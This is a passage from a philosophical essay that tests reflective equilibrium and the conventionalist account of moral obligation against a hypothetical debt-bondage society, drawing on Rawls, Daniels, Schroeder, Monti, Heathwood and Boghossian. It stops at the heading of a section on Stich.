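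Rawls counts only some of a competent judge's judgements as considered judgements. The judge must be deciding a real conflict of interests, after looking into the facts and hearing everyone concerned, and must not stand to gain or lose by the result. The judge must also feel certain of the decision and must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical theory. Competent judges at other times and places must also have decided similar cases in the same way. Rawls then looks for principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same decisions, case by case.

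The requirement that judges agree would matter a great deal to the visitor, because if competent people in the two countries disagree about debt-bondage, neither side's view of it is a considered judgement. The principles would then have to come from cases that nobody disputes.

By 1971 Rawls had relaxed his conditions, asking only that people be reasonably well informed, not be frightened or upset, have nothing to gain, and have some confidence in what they think. A member of the bondage society can meet these conditions and begin by approving of bondage.

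Rawls used the method to support a theory of justice based on an imaginary contract, though the method does not require one. He asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. If those principles conflict with our considered judgements, we can redescribe the contract or give up the judgements. Even the firmest judgements, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, are only "provisional fixed points". When principles and judgements agree, they are in equilibrium. The equilibrium is reflective because we know which principles our judgements follow and what supports those principles.

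### A narrow equilibrium in the bondage society

Suppose a potter in the bondage society neither lends nor borrows. She has lived under the code all her life, and she starts with these judgements:

1. A lender may hold a debtor who cannot repay until he has worked off the debt.
2. People ought to do what they have agreed to do.
3. Everyone should help to compensate a family that loses its house in a flood.
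4. A lender may hold a widow for a debt that her husband concealed from her.
5. Anyone who shelters a runaway debtor should be flogged.

She sets aside the last judgement because she formed it in a rage, on the day a runaway stole her winter stores. She looks for a principle that would explain the others and tries "People must bear the cost of risks they agreed to take." This explains why debtors must work off their debts and why flood victims, who never agreed to be flooded, get help. The potter can therefore answer the lender's daughter, who argued that bondage violates the society's own principle about bad luck.

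The widow, however, agreed to nothing, so the potter must change either her principle or her judgement about widows. Because she was never very sure of that judgement, she gives it up, and her principle now agrees with her remaining judgements. In a 1974 paper, Rawls called this a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person finds principles that fit her initial judgements and makes only small corrections to those judgements.

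Even this limited procedure can surprise people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003) gives the example of someone who thinks that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. After considering various cases, she notices that everyone ages but nobody changes race. If a rule treats people differently at different ages and applies over their whole lives, it need not give anyone less than anyone else. She may decide that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

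But the farmer remains in bondage under the potter's narrow equilibrium, which mostly describes the morality she already had. Rawls compared this kind of inquiry to working out the grammar behind a native speaker's sense of which sentences are correct, and in 1974 he called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology".

Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks that reflective equilibrium most clearly suits the study of grammar. Linguists ask native speakers which sentences sound right, look for rules that fit most of the answers, and reject a few answers as mistakes. They can treat speakers as authorities because a language is a tool for communicating and would not work if its users did not know how to use it. So English could not turn out to have the grammar of German without anyone knowing.

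A conventionalist could say the same about the bondage code. If a morality is only what people in a society follow and demand of one another, its members can hardly all be wrong about it, and the potter has described it well. But the visitor knows what the code is and wants to know whether people should follow it.

### Widening the search

Daniels (2010), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (first published in 1979), attributes part of the difficulty to the common view that a moral theory consists of moral judgements and the principles that account for them. On this view, it is very hard to justify a theory without giving the judgements some special authority. Daniels therefore adds a third element, background theories about such things as human psychology, how societies work and what morality is for.

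Some of these theories are philosophical. Kauppinen and Hirvelä explain in *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) that Rawls assumes persons are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between persons were less important, which makes it easier to justify harming one person to benefit others. Anyone who wants to offset the farmer's nine years with thirty neighbours' cheap loans therefore has a reason to prefer Parfit's view.

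To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, a person considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and the relevant background theories, and may revise anything. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this and compared his own theory with only a few familiar alternatives.

Suppose the visitor proposes a rival to the potter's principle: "Nobody should lose their liberty through bad luck." It conflicts with her approval of bondage, so in a narrow equilibrium she would have little reason to consider it. This time she considers the arguments for each principle.

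Her principle relies on the farmer having agreed to the risk, but he agreed because his family was hungry and nobody offered him other terms. The visitor asks her about a ferryman who demands a drowning man's house before pulling him out. The potter is certain that the ferryman may not keep the house. She concludes that people need not bear the cost of a risk they accepted only because they were desperate, and she changes her principle to "People must bear the cost of risks they *freely* agreed to take," which no longer covers the farmer.

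She also learns from old harvest records that drought ruins careful and careless farmers alike, though she had believed that careful farmers seldom fail. She had assumed that nobody would lend without bondage, but lenders across the border have for generations taken a share of later harvests instead. And she hears that the code began in a famine, when a few families held all the grain. This does not prove the code wrong, but it makes her less inclined to treat her lifelong confidence in it as evidence that it is right.

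She now has little reason to keep her first judgement, at least about farmers like this one. She still believes that people should keep agreements, but she makes an exception for the desperate, and the visitor's principle explains the help for flood victims as well as her own did. So she concludes that the lender should let the farmer go. A borrower who had other offers and gambled the money away is a harder case, and she may need to think about whether anybody can sign away nine years of freedom.

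The potter doesn't have to reach this conclusion. She could continue to approve of bondage and decide that the ferryman may have the house after all, but she would then have to accept many other bargains that now seem outrageous to her. If lending had collapsed across the border, she might reasonably have kept the code.

Nobody in the potter's society had agreed to the visitor's principle, so according to the argument for relativism it could not show that their code was mistaken. But the potter can test the principle against everything else she believes without accepting it in advance. A conventionalist can insist that the code remains correct until the society changes it. But conventionalism is itself a theory about morality, so in a wide equilibrium the potter has to weigh it against her other beliefs, including her belief that the code was wrong before anyone noticed.

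### Support from somewhere else

The potter's belief about desperate bargains helps her because the ferryman gives her a reason for it that is separate from her views on debt. Daniels requires background theories to support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgements that the principle already fits. Otherwise the wide equilibrium would add nothing to the narrow one. If she had thought that hungry people cannot agree freely only because it seemed wrong to hold the farmer, she would have been counting one judgement twice.

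The same requirement applies to the creditors. Suppose they defend the code with the theory that debtors are naturally idle, and their only evidence is that idle people deserve bondage and debtors are in bondage. The theory then adds no support for the code.

The philosopher Michael DePaul thought the requirement unnecessary, because anyone who invents background beliefs to suit her moral judgements is not following the method. But people can also do this unintentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a further use for the requirement, by analogy with science. A generalisation may fit every observation so far by accident, and checking whether it fits theories with their own evidence is one way to find out. Critics reply that one could simply look at more cases. The potter did both when she considered the ferryman and the harvest records.

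### Why no norm has to come last

The regress of justification arises only if support runs in one direction, and coherentists deny that it does. The potter's judgement about the ferryman supports her principle about free agreement, and the principle explains why the ferryman acts wrongly. Her views about luck and the purpose of lending bear on both. If a creditor asks her to justify any one of these beliefs, she can appeal to the others, so none has to be the final justification.

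The potter's beliefs include facts about rainfall and lending that she learned in other ways, and those facts could have counted against her. A creditor who argues in a circle, from the code to the agreement and back, might say that he is doing the same as the potter, but his two claims depend entirely on each other.

At most, this entitles her to believe that people ought to keep free agreements. The regress of authority remains.

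Philosophers also disagree about where her entitlement comes from. On the coherentist reading, which most adopt, it comes from the way her beliefs fit together. On the other reading, her considered judgements are modest foundations. They carry some weight of their own, though not enough to justify anything alone, and she can still revise them. The second reading draws support from the fact that even an elegant principle has no influence on the result unless she finds it convincing.

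Kauppinen and Hirvelä argue that coherence alone cannot justify a belief, because false beliefs can support one another as well as true ones do. A coherentist could reply that belonging to a coherent set of beliefs makes a moral judgement true. But torture might then be wrong for one person and permissible for another, which is relativism. Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that some judgements must be credible independently of coherence, which then adds to their credibility.

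Witnesses provide a simple model of this. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and *n* independent witnesses, each of whom is right with probability *r*, all say that it is true. The probability that they are right is

*r*ⁿ / (*r*ⁿ + (1 − *r*)ⁿ).

If each witness is right 60 per cent of the time, the probability is about 69 per cent with two witnesses and 88 per cent with five. If each is right only half the time, it stays at 50 per cent however many agree. Agreement can therefore strengthen weak evidence, but it cannot produce evidence from nothing. And if all five witnesses heard the story from the same person, their agreement adds nothing to that person's word. (The model is only an analogy, since many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, and it is unclear how to assign probabilities to such truths.)

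This makes the society's agreement about bondage much weaker evidence for the code. Thousands of people may approve of the code, but their judgements are not independent if they all learned to approve of it from the same customs.

Millgram objects to the coherentist reading for a different reason, which is that equilibrium does not guarantee coherence. A political party may add one promise to its platform to keep one faction from leaving and another to satisfy a second faction. The platform is then in equilibrium, but nobody should expect it to be coherent. The potter could likewise settle on views that she no longer feels any pressure to change but that make little sense together.

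### Coherent prejudices

Daniels traces the main objection to an old dispute in which egoists and utilitarians oppose testing moral theories against commonly held judgements. Richard Brandt, one of the method's leading critics, argued that the strength of a belief does not show how credible it is. If people's initial judgements are not credible, making them consistent is only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Hare also thought that considered judgements could be products of prejudice and upbringing.

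Peter Singer, a utilitarian, suggested in 1974 that our moral judgements may all come from abandoned religions, warped ideas about sex, or customs that helped some group to survive long ago. If so, he thought, we should forget those judgements and start again from principles as close to self-evident as we can find. Approval of bondage fits the description of a survival custom well, since the code may once have been the only way to get grain out of the barns during a famine.

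O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls against Hare and Singer by arguing that Rawls relies on a consensus among competent judges rather than on anyone's bare intuitions. A consensus alone is not much help, because it can be a shared prejudice. It helps more if the competent judges must include people who grew up under different moral codes, as Rawls's 1951 paper seems to require.

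A stronger reply is that a wide equilibrium can take account of the critics' arguments. Singer later discussed the finding that most people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, though they accept diverting the trolley so that it kills someone else. He thought evolution had given people an emotional aversion to violence at close quarters, and that the distance is morally irrelevant. Anyone persuaded by this can adopt it as a background theory and discount the judgement against pushing the man, much as the potter gave less weight to her approval of bondage after hearing about the famine.

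The critics also need some moral judgements of their own. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that evolution presumably encouraged people to value their families' survival, but that this does not discredit the belief that survival is good. To say that an influence distorts our judgements, we have to know something about what is morally relevant. Singer uses one moral judgement, that distance doesn't matter, to reject another, and this is how people revise their beliefs in reflective equilibrium.

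But nobody can correct for a distortion they have not noticed. Until the potter learned the code's history, the method allowed her to rely on her confidence in the code. Careful thought may not expose such influences either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

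### A person who starts from monstrous judgements

In a 2010 paper, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who believes that morality requires people to kill at random now and then. She may be calm, well informed and confident, and have nothing to gain. Her belief would then be a considered judgement, because Rawls's conditions concern how people form a judgement, not its content. If the belief survived her reflection, she would hold it in reflective equilibrium, yet it seems absurd to call the belief reasonable.

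One remedy would be to admit only judgements that are already justified. Most defenders reject this because they think people need the whole process to work out which judgements are justified. Yuri Cath replies that a single monstrous belief would probably not survive, since it would conflict with nearly everything else the person believed. To keep it, she would need many other bad judgements and probably false background theories. Cath thinks such a person would be terribly wrong but not obviously unreasonable.

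Kauppinen and Hirvelä compare two people who hold the murderous belief. Anna has tested it against her other judgements, rival principles and the best arguments she could find, while Bella has never questioned it. Neither is justified in holding it, but Anna has inquired responsibly, and it is hard to say what more she could have done. On this view, reflective equilibrium is a good method of inquiry, but it does not guarantee a justified belief.

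Cath's reply is less reassuring for a whole society. A lone believer in random killing is unlikely to have a complete set of supporting beliefs, but a society with a settled code can teach its members one. People who grow up with bondage may also learn that debtors are idle, that debts are sacred, and that the gods send drought to those who deserve it. The potter could come to reject bondage because some of her beliefs, such as the one about the ferryman, had little to do with the code, and because she could check the harvest records. Someone without such beliefs or records might reflect just as carefully and still approve of bondage.

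### The charge that the method is empty

Defenders of reflective equilibrium accept every good criticism as one more thing to consider, which exposes them to the complaint that they have no method at all. Singer called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz thought it simply returned philosophers to their usual arguments about which theories and methods are best. It also has so many versions that it can be hard to say what someone who follows it must do. Kauppinen and Hirvelä identify eight two-way choices, such as whether to use all intuitions or only considered judgements, which give 256 versions.

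Scanlon largely accepts the charge but thinks it does little to undermine the method. The method still rules out treating any class of beliefs as justified before the process begins, or excluding any class of considered judgements from it. It therefore conflicts with Singer's proposal to set particular judgements aside and with Hare's attempt to derive moral conclusions from the logic of "ought". These restrictions give the method some content, but they mostly just rule out starting points.

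Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, consider eight common objections and ask what the method would have to be like to survive all of them. They point out that without further restrictions, people could reach equilibrium trivially. The potter could pick any theory and change all her judgements to match it, or take any consistent list of her judgements and call it her theory.

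To prevent the first trick, they require the final position to respect the judgements that went into it. People can change these judgements more than is strictly necessary, but not so much that the position is about a different subject. For example, someone who ends up denying that promises have any normative force hardly has a theory of promises. To prevent the second, they require the principles to have theoretical virtues such as simplicity and wide scope, which a mere list lacks. This also gives people a reason to revise judgements that are already consistent, which helps answer Brandt's charge of re-shuffling.

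Their other two requirements are coherence, including support from background theories, and some credibility that does not come from coherence. In reply to Brandt, they say that only some of the judgements that survive need this independent credibility, not everything a person believes at the start. They think that people's sense of what is credible is probably a fair guide to what is credible, and that anyone who is not a sceptic has to assume something like this. As for monstrous judgements, no method can turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones, and some starting points may never lead to an equilibrium.

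They treat equilibrium as an ideal that people can approach without reaching. They also give up the claim that the method reliably leads to truth, and say that it provides the kind of justification needed for *understanding* a subject. Kauppinen and Hirvelä likewise think the method is best suited to achieving understanding. For example, someone who knows that it is wrong to bomb civilians but holds principles that permit it cannot explain why it is wrong or tell what would make a similar case different.

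This seems to be the most defensible version of the method, but it gives the visitor less support than the potter's change of mind might suggest. The potter's new view is better than her old one in ways the creditors can recognise, since it fits the facts about harvests and lending and explains more of what she believes. But the creditors can still ask whether it is true, and careful people who start from different beliefs may reach a different equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun also leave open how much independent credibility the surviving judgements need. In the bondage society, this could determine whether the potter's certainty about one ferryman should outweigh a whole country's confidence in its code.

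## Whether an agreement can bind without a prior duty to keep it

The potter may be entitled to believe that people ought to keep the agreements they freely make, but her belief does not explain what makes an agreement binding. The regress of authority is the argument that agreement alone could never explain this, because people would first need a duty to keep their agreements. Many philosophers since Cudworth have considered this argument decisive. Schroeder replies that the simplest form of the argument depends on confusing two claims that the same words can express.

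### Two meanings of "you ought to do what you agreed to do"

Conventionalists have to admit that agreements are special, since most relations between a person and an act create no duties. In Schroeder's example, nobody has to do something because they are exactly thirty miles south of a piece of paper that describes it in Sanskrit. If agreeing to do something does create a duty, it must be true that people ought to do what they have agreed to do. This could mean either of two things:

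- **Conditional claim:** For every act, if people have agreed to do it, they ought to do it.
- **Categorical claim:** There is something that people already ought to do, namely whatever they have agreed to do.

The conditional claim could be true in a world where nobody had ever agreed to anything and nobody had any duties. The categorical claim, by contrast, can be true only if people have a duty before they agree to anything.

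Schroeder makes this distinction for God's commands, but it applies equally to agreements. A conventionalist needs only the conditional claim to explain why the farmer's handshake matters and the piece of paper does not. That claim does not itself give anyone a duty, so a theory that traces every duty to an agreement does not have to trace the claim to an agreement too. Cudworth's argument works only if the conventionalist must accept the categorical claim, which does not follow from the conditional one.

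### The Standard Model

Schroeder noticed that philosophers who like Cudworth's argument are rarely troubled when someone points out this gap. He suspects they assume that conditional claims about duty always need support from categorical ones, and he illustrates the assumption with a road trip. People can drive from Philadelphia to Anchorage because they can drive from Philadelphia to Destruction Bay, a settlement on the way. This explanation works only if anyone who can reach Destruction Bay by car can also reach Anchorage, which is true only because a road connects the two.

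Some duties work in the same way. A poetry teacher tells a class to spend an hour every morning writing about whatever they are thinking about. If Rachel, one of the students, wakes up thinking about feather pillows, she ought to write about them that day. Her thoughts affect what she ought to write only because she already has the assignment.

Schroeder calls this pattern the Standard Model. An explanation that a person ought to do A because of some fact follows the model if:

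1. there is a further act, B, that the person ought to do;
2. the person ought to do B for some reason other than that fact alone; and
3. the fact explains why doing A is a way of doing B.

In the farmer's case, A is working for the lender, B is keeping his agreements, and the relevant fact is that he agreed to do the work. If every explanation of a duty had to follow this model, Cudworth's argument would succeed. A conventionalist would have to explain the duty to keep agreements by a further agreement, which could create a duty only if people already had a duty to keep agreements.

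The assumption would also refute moral relativism very quickly. If anything explained why two people had different duties, the explanation would eventually have to appeal to something that both ought to do. Many people find it easier to see why John, who likes skiing, ought to ski than why everyone, whatever they are like, ought to love their neighbour. If all explanations followed the Standard Model, John could have this reason to ski only because there was already something that everyone ought to do. It would then be incoherent to doubt that at least one requirement applies to everyone.

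This is a strong conclusion to draw from an assumption about explanation, and the assumption causes trouble for objectivists too. Suppose someone holds that whenever people ought to do something, this is because it will do the most good. By the Standard Model, that explanation relies on a prior duty to do the most good. The theory then has to explain this duty by the fact that doing the most good will do the most good, which explains nothing. The same difficulty arises for every other theory that traces all duties to a single source. A visitor who accepts any such theory cannot use the repaired argument against the creditors without giving up the theory.

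### What a duty might consist in

Schroeder thinks some explanations work differently. Marcus is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee. If he went to the South Pole, he would not be north of anywhere, but it would still be true that if he were in Milwaukee, he would be north of Chicago. So this conditional does not depend on his already being north of some other place. It is true because Milwaukee is north of Chicago and to be north of a place *just is* to be somewhere that is north of it.

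Schroeder calls this the Constitutive Model. A conventionalist could similarly say that the farmer's duty to stay consists in his having agreed to stay. On this view, no prior duty is needed, so the regress does not begin.

Cudworth and Richard Price anticipated this reply. Price argued that if "right" merely meant "commanded", the statement that it is right to obey a command would mean only that obeying a command is obeying a command. Yet people can sensibly wonder whether they ought to obey. G. E. Moore later made a similar point famous as the Open Question Argument. The farmer can likewise ask, "I agreed to stay, but ought I to?" without seeming confused about his question.

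The regress therefore depends on a separate argument. It is unclear whether that argument succeeds, since people could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O even though it was. Schroeder uses this dependence to explain why Cudworth's argument persuades more people when it targets divine commands than when it targets the view that duty consists in doing the most good. People find that view more believable, so they feel less need for a prior duty.

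By this measure, conventionalism looks weak in the farmer's case. It is hard to believe that his duty consists only in having accepted the one offer of seed available to him, from a family that held all the grain. The conventionalist could say that duty consists in having agreed *on fair terms*, but would then have to explain what makes terms fair.

### A moral truth that nobody made

Even if the regress stops here, conventionalists have not traced all of morality to agreement. In *Could Morality Have a Source?*, Heathwood (2012) argues that any theory that derives morality from people's attitudes or practices leaves at least one moral truth without a source.

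He starts from W. D. Ross, who held that anyone who makes a promise thereby has a duty to keep it, though other duties may outweigh it. Ross thought nothing further explained this principle, which was as much a part of the universe as the axioms of geometry. Some philosophers find that incredible and ask where such a rule could have come from. But the principle "If a group has agreed on something, its members thereby have a duty to do it" has the same form. If Ross's principle is a moral claim, so is this one. A group could not make it true by agreeing on it, because that would require a further principle about what groups can make true.

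Heathwood thinks it does not help to say that a duty *just is* what people have agreed on, because this is also a moral claim. Together with plain facts about who agreed to what, it implies that the farmer ought to stay, and nobody who thinks there are no duties could accept the claim. It resembles a truth of geometry, that to be a triangle is to be a three-sided polygon. Nothing seems to make that true, not even the meaning of the word "triangle", since it would have been true even if there had never been any words.

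Heathwood does not conclude that such theories are false. A conventionalist can say that all *duties* come from agreement and still accept one moral truth that does not, the principle that agreements bind. A relativist can probably accept this too, because that principle gives the visitor no argument against bondage. But the relativist can then no longer object that universal moral truths are mysterious because nobody made them. The visitor's claim that nobody may hold another person in bondage also relies on a truth that nobody made, so the relativist needs some other reason to reject it.

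### Monti's puzzle

The legal philosopher Ezequiel Monti looks for a middle way. In his view some obligations clearly do not depend on convention, and the puzzle is how any could. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, sets the puzzle out in six steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. A *weakly* conventional obligation is an obligation to do what a convention requires that exists because of that convention.
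2. A *genuinely* conventional obligation is a weakly conventional one whose explanation does not follow the Standard Model.
3. Only reasons for doing an act can give someone an obligation to do it. So conventions can change people's obligations only by changing what they have reason to do.
4. Conventions can change what people have reason to do only in the way that the Standard Model describes.
5. So conventions can change people's obligations only in that way.
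6. So there are weakly conventional obligations, but no genuinely conventional ones.

The rule of the road fits this reasoning well. Drivers ought not to put lives at risk, whatever the convention is, and the convention only determines which side of the road is dangerous. Where everyone else keeps right, a driver on the left puts lives at risk.

A convention can also give someone an obligation to frustrate it. Suppose a society requires people to return runaway slaves to their owners, and a man knows where his friend Joe is hiding. He ought to help Joe escape. Because of the convention, anyone he tells will probably send Joe back, so he ought to tell nobody. The convention helps explain this obligation, but the obligation is not conventional even in the weak sense, because it is not an obligation to do what the convention requires. Someone who knew where a runaway debtor was sleeping might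 have the same kind of obligation under the bondage code.

Monti doubts that the Standard Model covers every case. A common suggestion is that people should follow a convention to repay others whose efforts benefit them. Monti imagines a neighbourhood where everyone is supposed to help clean the park on the first Sunday of the month. A well-known artist enjoys the park but prefers to play football on Sundays. To repay his neighbours, he makes art for the streets around them, at some sacrifice to himself, and they value it far more than they would value his help with the cleaning. Some of them still blame him for staying away. They may be right to, but he has more than repaid them, so any wrong he did cannot be a failure to repay.

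### Holding one another to account

Monti rejects step 3. In his account, to have an obligation is to be accountable, meaning that someone else can appropriately demand that you do the act and blame you if you fail without an excuse. He argues that a practice of making such demands can make them appropriate, even if the practice gives nobody a reason to comply.

Monti's example is a block of flats where residents expect one another not to hold parties after eight in the evening. He once went downstairs at eleven and told his neighbour Ann to end hers. In doing so he treated her as accountable to him. But they have equal standing, so he cannot claim a right to make this demand of her while denying her the same right. When she later tells him to finish his niece's birthday party by eight, any objection he could raise would also count against his own earlier demand. Monti concludes that her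 demand is appropriate, and that he is therefore under an obligation.

This works only when people justify their demands by pointing to the practice. Monti also describes demanding that Ann stop beating her dog. That demand depended on the dog's suffering, and if it was justified, Ann was accountable before he said anything.

It must also be valuable for people to be accountable to one another in this way. Otherwise, Monti says, if all the members of a society demanded that runaway slaves be returned, they would thereby be obliged to return them. But value alone is not enough. Suppose it would be good if residents had to keep flowers on their balconies. Until they begin to expect this of each other, Ann cannot blame a neighbour for having none. The first people to make such demands make them too early, though they may have good reason to do so, as a way of inviting others to start a worthwhile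 practice.

Monti's solution avoids a prior duty to follow conventions, but the step from "I cannot object" to "your demand is appropriate" seems doubtful. A man who makes unjustified demands may have no standing to complain when others make similar demands of him, but that does not justify their demands or his. The value condition helps only in part, since Monti himself says that the value of being accountable does not make anyone accountable.

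The Standard Model may also apply to Monti's explanation of why accountable people have a reason to comply. He appeals to a reason to respect others, which requires acting as they may appropriately demand, so complying is a way of doing something that people already had reason to do. Monti can answer that the obligation exists before this reason does. That may show that the obligation doesn't fit the Standard Model, but the farmer wanted a reason to stay, and the reason Monti gives may still fit it.

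### Whether the bondage code could bind the farmer

On Monti's account, if the farmer used to scold neighbours for sheltering runaways and told them it was against the rules here, he treated himself as accountable under the same rule. If he never held anyone to the code, the basic argument does not apply to him.

Monti extends the argument to conventions that give people different roles. In his imaginary Quiet Valley, noise from the houses on high ground disturbs only the people on low ground, and vice versa. By convention, people in the upper houses hold no parties at night, and people in the lower houses hold none during the day. Susan, who lives in a lower house, demands quiet nights from the people above but asks nothing of her own neighbours. Monti thinks she still has to keep quiet during the day, because each restriction is fully valuable only as part of an arrangement that includes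 the other.

The bondage code also has two sides, since the debtor has to stay and the lender has to release him when he has worked off the debt. If the farmer demands his release after nine years because the code requires it, the lender may reply that the farmer has accepted his own side of the code too. So the code's two-sided form does not excuse the farmer. Whether the code binds him then depends on whether there is any value in debtors and lenders being accountable to each other on these terms.

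Monti would presumably say there is not, as he does about returning slaves. The creditors will answer that the code is valuable because it keeps loans cheap. If value means whatever a society values, the condition rules out very little, since slaveholding societies have valued slavery. If the creditors can be wrong about what is valuable, the visitor can criticise their code by a standard they never agreed on, and the third step of the argument for relativism fails. Monti has to allow that they can be wrong, because he added the condition to exclude conventions that their own participants support.

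Monti also classifies conventional obligations as nonmoral, because they do not come from independent reasons to do what they require. His theory is therefore of limited use to someone who thinks *moral* norms are conventions.

### Other accounts of how agreements bind

Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, compare two philosophers who distinguish even more sharply between being bound and being morally required. Margaret Gilbert and the early twentieth-century German philosopher Adolf Reinach both hold that every promise creates an obligation, and that this obligation doesn't depend on any moral principle. Gilbert thinks the obligation arises because the two parties jointly commit themselves to a plan. Reinach thinks promises create obligations by their nature, and that nothing deeper explains this. Salice and Massin prefer Reinach's view.

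Both philosophers accept that even a promise to do something terrible creates an obligation, though other considerations can outweigh it. If the farmer promised nine years of work, he owes it to the lender, who has a special standing to claim it. But this does not settle whether he should stay. Reinach says that to know whether someone should fulfil a promise, we have to look beyond the obligation to the moral duty based on it. He escapes the regress by making the obligation weaker than the one the farmer was asking about.

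Laura Valentini, by contrast, accepts a prior duty. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024), she imagines a camper who leaves some pots outside a tent. While the camper is away, a stranger cooks lunch in one, cleans it and puts it back. The stranger has done no damage but still seems to have wronged the owner. On her account, this is because people are committed to rules about property, and we ought to respect their commitments if these are authentic and morally permissible and if respecting them is not too burdensome for us.

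Valentini's account fits the Standard Model exactly, with respect for other people's commitments as the further duty. On this account, the bondage code has no force if holding debtors is morally impermissible, or if people support the code only because of coercion or brainwashing. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts both that we have this duty and that Valentini's conditions are informative.

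*All Together Now* defends conventional duties by comparing them with laws. Citizens of a reasonably just state should obey a law even without proof that this particular law is necessary. Similarly, if people need some system of social institutions, each of its norms binds them unless there is a strong enough moral objection to it. A norm that requires parents to bind their daughters' feet is open to such an objection, so it has no moral force at all.

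Monti and Valentini disagree about whether a prior duty is necessary, but both, like *All Together Now*, use a standard that does not come from convention to limit which conventions can bind. Someone who thinks that *all* moral norms are conventional cannot rely on these limits, because on that view people would first have to agree on them.

### Whether people need moral concepts first

In *Relativism* (2019), Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva give another reason to doubt that moral values could come purely from agreement. Replying to Harman's comparison of moralities with games, they argue that people can invent football without already having the idea of football, but can't negotiate about what is good or obligatory unless they already know what "good" means and how to apply it.

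Boghossian, who rejects relativism himself, compares this with an argument about logic in W. V. Quine's *Truth by Convention* (1936). Some philosophers thought that logical truths hold because people adopted conventions about words such as "if". There are infinitely many valid inferences, so people could not approve them one at a time. They would need a general convention, for example that whenever "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" are true, "*q*" is true.

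Suppose they know that the river has flooded, and that if the river has flooded, the road is closed. To conclude from their convention that the road is closed, they have to reason that the convention covers every case of this form, that this is such a case, and that it therefore covers this one. But that is a logical inference too. If they adopt another convention to permit it, they need a further inference to apply that convention, and so on. Fox (2010) quotes Quine's remark that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions". Fox also explains the related difficulty that people would have to introduce the basic notions of logic without already using them.

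The comparison with morality is only partial. People need logic to apply the rule that creditors may hold their debtors, but they do not need another *moral* rule. Both arguments include the claim that people must already have the relevant concepts, and know how to use them, before they can adopt a convention.

Boghossian doubts this claim about morality. People might establish a moral norm through their actions, without stating or accepting any moral proposition. They could punish those who do a certain thing, teach children not to do it, and encourage one another to feel anger or resentment towards anyone who does. The conventions of language must have begun without words, so wordless conventions are possible. The bondage code could have started when neighbours dragged the first runaways home and shunned those who had hidden them.

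It is less clear that this would be a *moral* norm from the start. Resenting someone seems to involve thinking that they have wronged you. If the neighbours had that thought, they already had a moral concept, and if they did not, they may only have been making threats. Perhaps the concept and the practice developed together, as the meanings of words presumably did. That would answer Baghramian and Coliva, whose argument requires the concept to come first.

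In his other reply, Boghossian grants that people need moral concepts before they can agree on moral norms, but denies that they also need moral beliefs. On his view, having the concept of wrongness means understanding its role in criticism, blame and resentment, and this does not settle which acts are wrong. Someone who doubts that it is wrong to torture people for fun may understand the word "wrong" and have appalling views, whereas someone who doubts that a quadrilateral has four sides does not understand the word "quadrilateral". The founders of a moral convention could therefore have the concept of wrongness and still be free to apply it to anything. Boghossian points out that morality would then have fewer limits than football, which has to restrict the use of hands.

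Even if people needed some moral beliefs first, those beliefs might be innate. Harman suggested that all humans share an abstract core of morality, as some linguists think they share a universal grammar. Baghramian and Coliva treat this as a major concession. Boghossian answers that a belief can be universal without being objectively true. The conventionalist would only have to say that every moral norm is either innate or conventional.

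That amendment might help the visitor in practice. If the creditors have an inborn aversion to cruelty, the visitor can appeal to it. But the appeal would work because the creditors happen to share the aversion, and it would not show that people who lack the aversion are mistaken.

Boghossian's replies seem to succeed against the argument about concepts. But they explain how a norm could come into force in a society, and the farmer was asking why he should obey a norm that is already in force.

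### What each side has to show

A defender of conventionalism has to make it plausible that the farmer's duty to stay consists only in an agreement. To do this, the defender must distinguish binding agreements from those people make because they are starving, without using a standard of fairness that nobody agreed on. Harman tried to do this by appealing to the group's wider agreement, but his answer fails where the group doesn't object to unfair bargains. A defender who accepts that result has to say that debtors in such a group do have a duty to stay.

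A critic who asks again why anyone should keep an agreement needs a further argument. One option is to show that every duty comes from an earlier one, but the critic must then explain how any theory that traces duty to a single source could survive. The other is to show that duty does not consist in agreement, and the bondage code may be the best evidence for this. If everyone in the society accepts the code, including the farmer, and it still seems clear that he has no duty to stay, then having a duty is not the same as having agreed. The creditors will reply that this seems clear only to people who grew up in other societies.

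## Whether reflection from different starting points would reach the same norms

The creditors' point about upbringing would matter less if careful reflection removed its influence. The potter grew up under the bondage code and still came to reject it, but partly because she was certain that a ferryman may not keep the house he demanded from a drowning man. Her neighbour the miller is just as certain that the ferryman may keep it, because the drowning man accepted the price. The miller is calm and well informed, and neither lends nor borrows. He considers the visitor's principle, reads the same harvest records as the potter, and still approves of the code.

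If reflective equilibrium justifies a moral belief, the potter and the miller are both justified, even though they contradict each other. Justification then seems relative to the person reflecting, or to a society if its members share their starting judgements. Reflection seemed to free the potter from her society's code, but it would lead back to relativism.

Many critics have made this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Annette Baier, who was not content to seek a theory that fitted her own considered judgements and accept that others would need a different one. A similar problem can arise for one person. Copp objected in 1985 that people can change their minds when no relevant fact has changed, so the standard of justification changes too. A person's judgements and principles might also fit together in several ways at any one time. Rawls admitted that even one person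 may have no unique equilibrium, but set the question aside.

### Stich on people who reason differently

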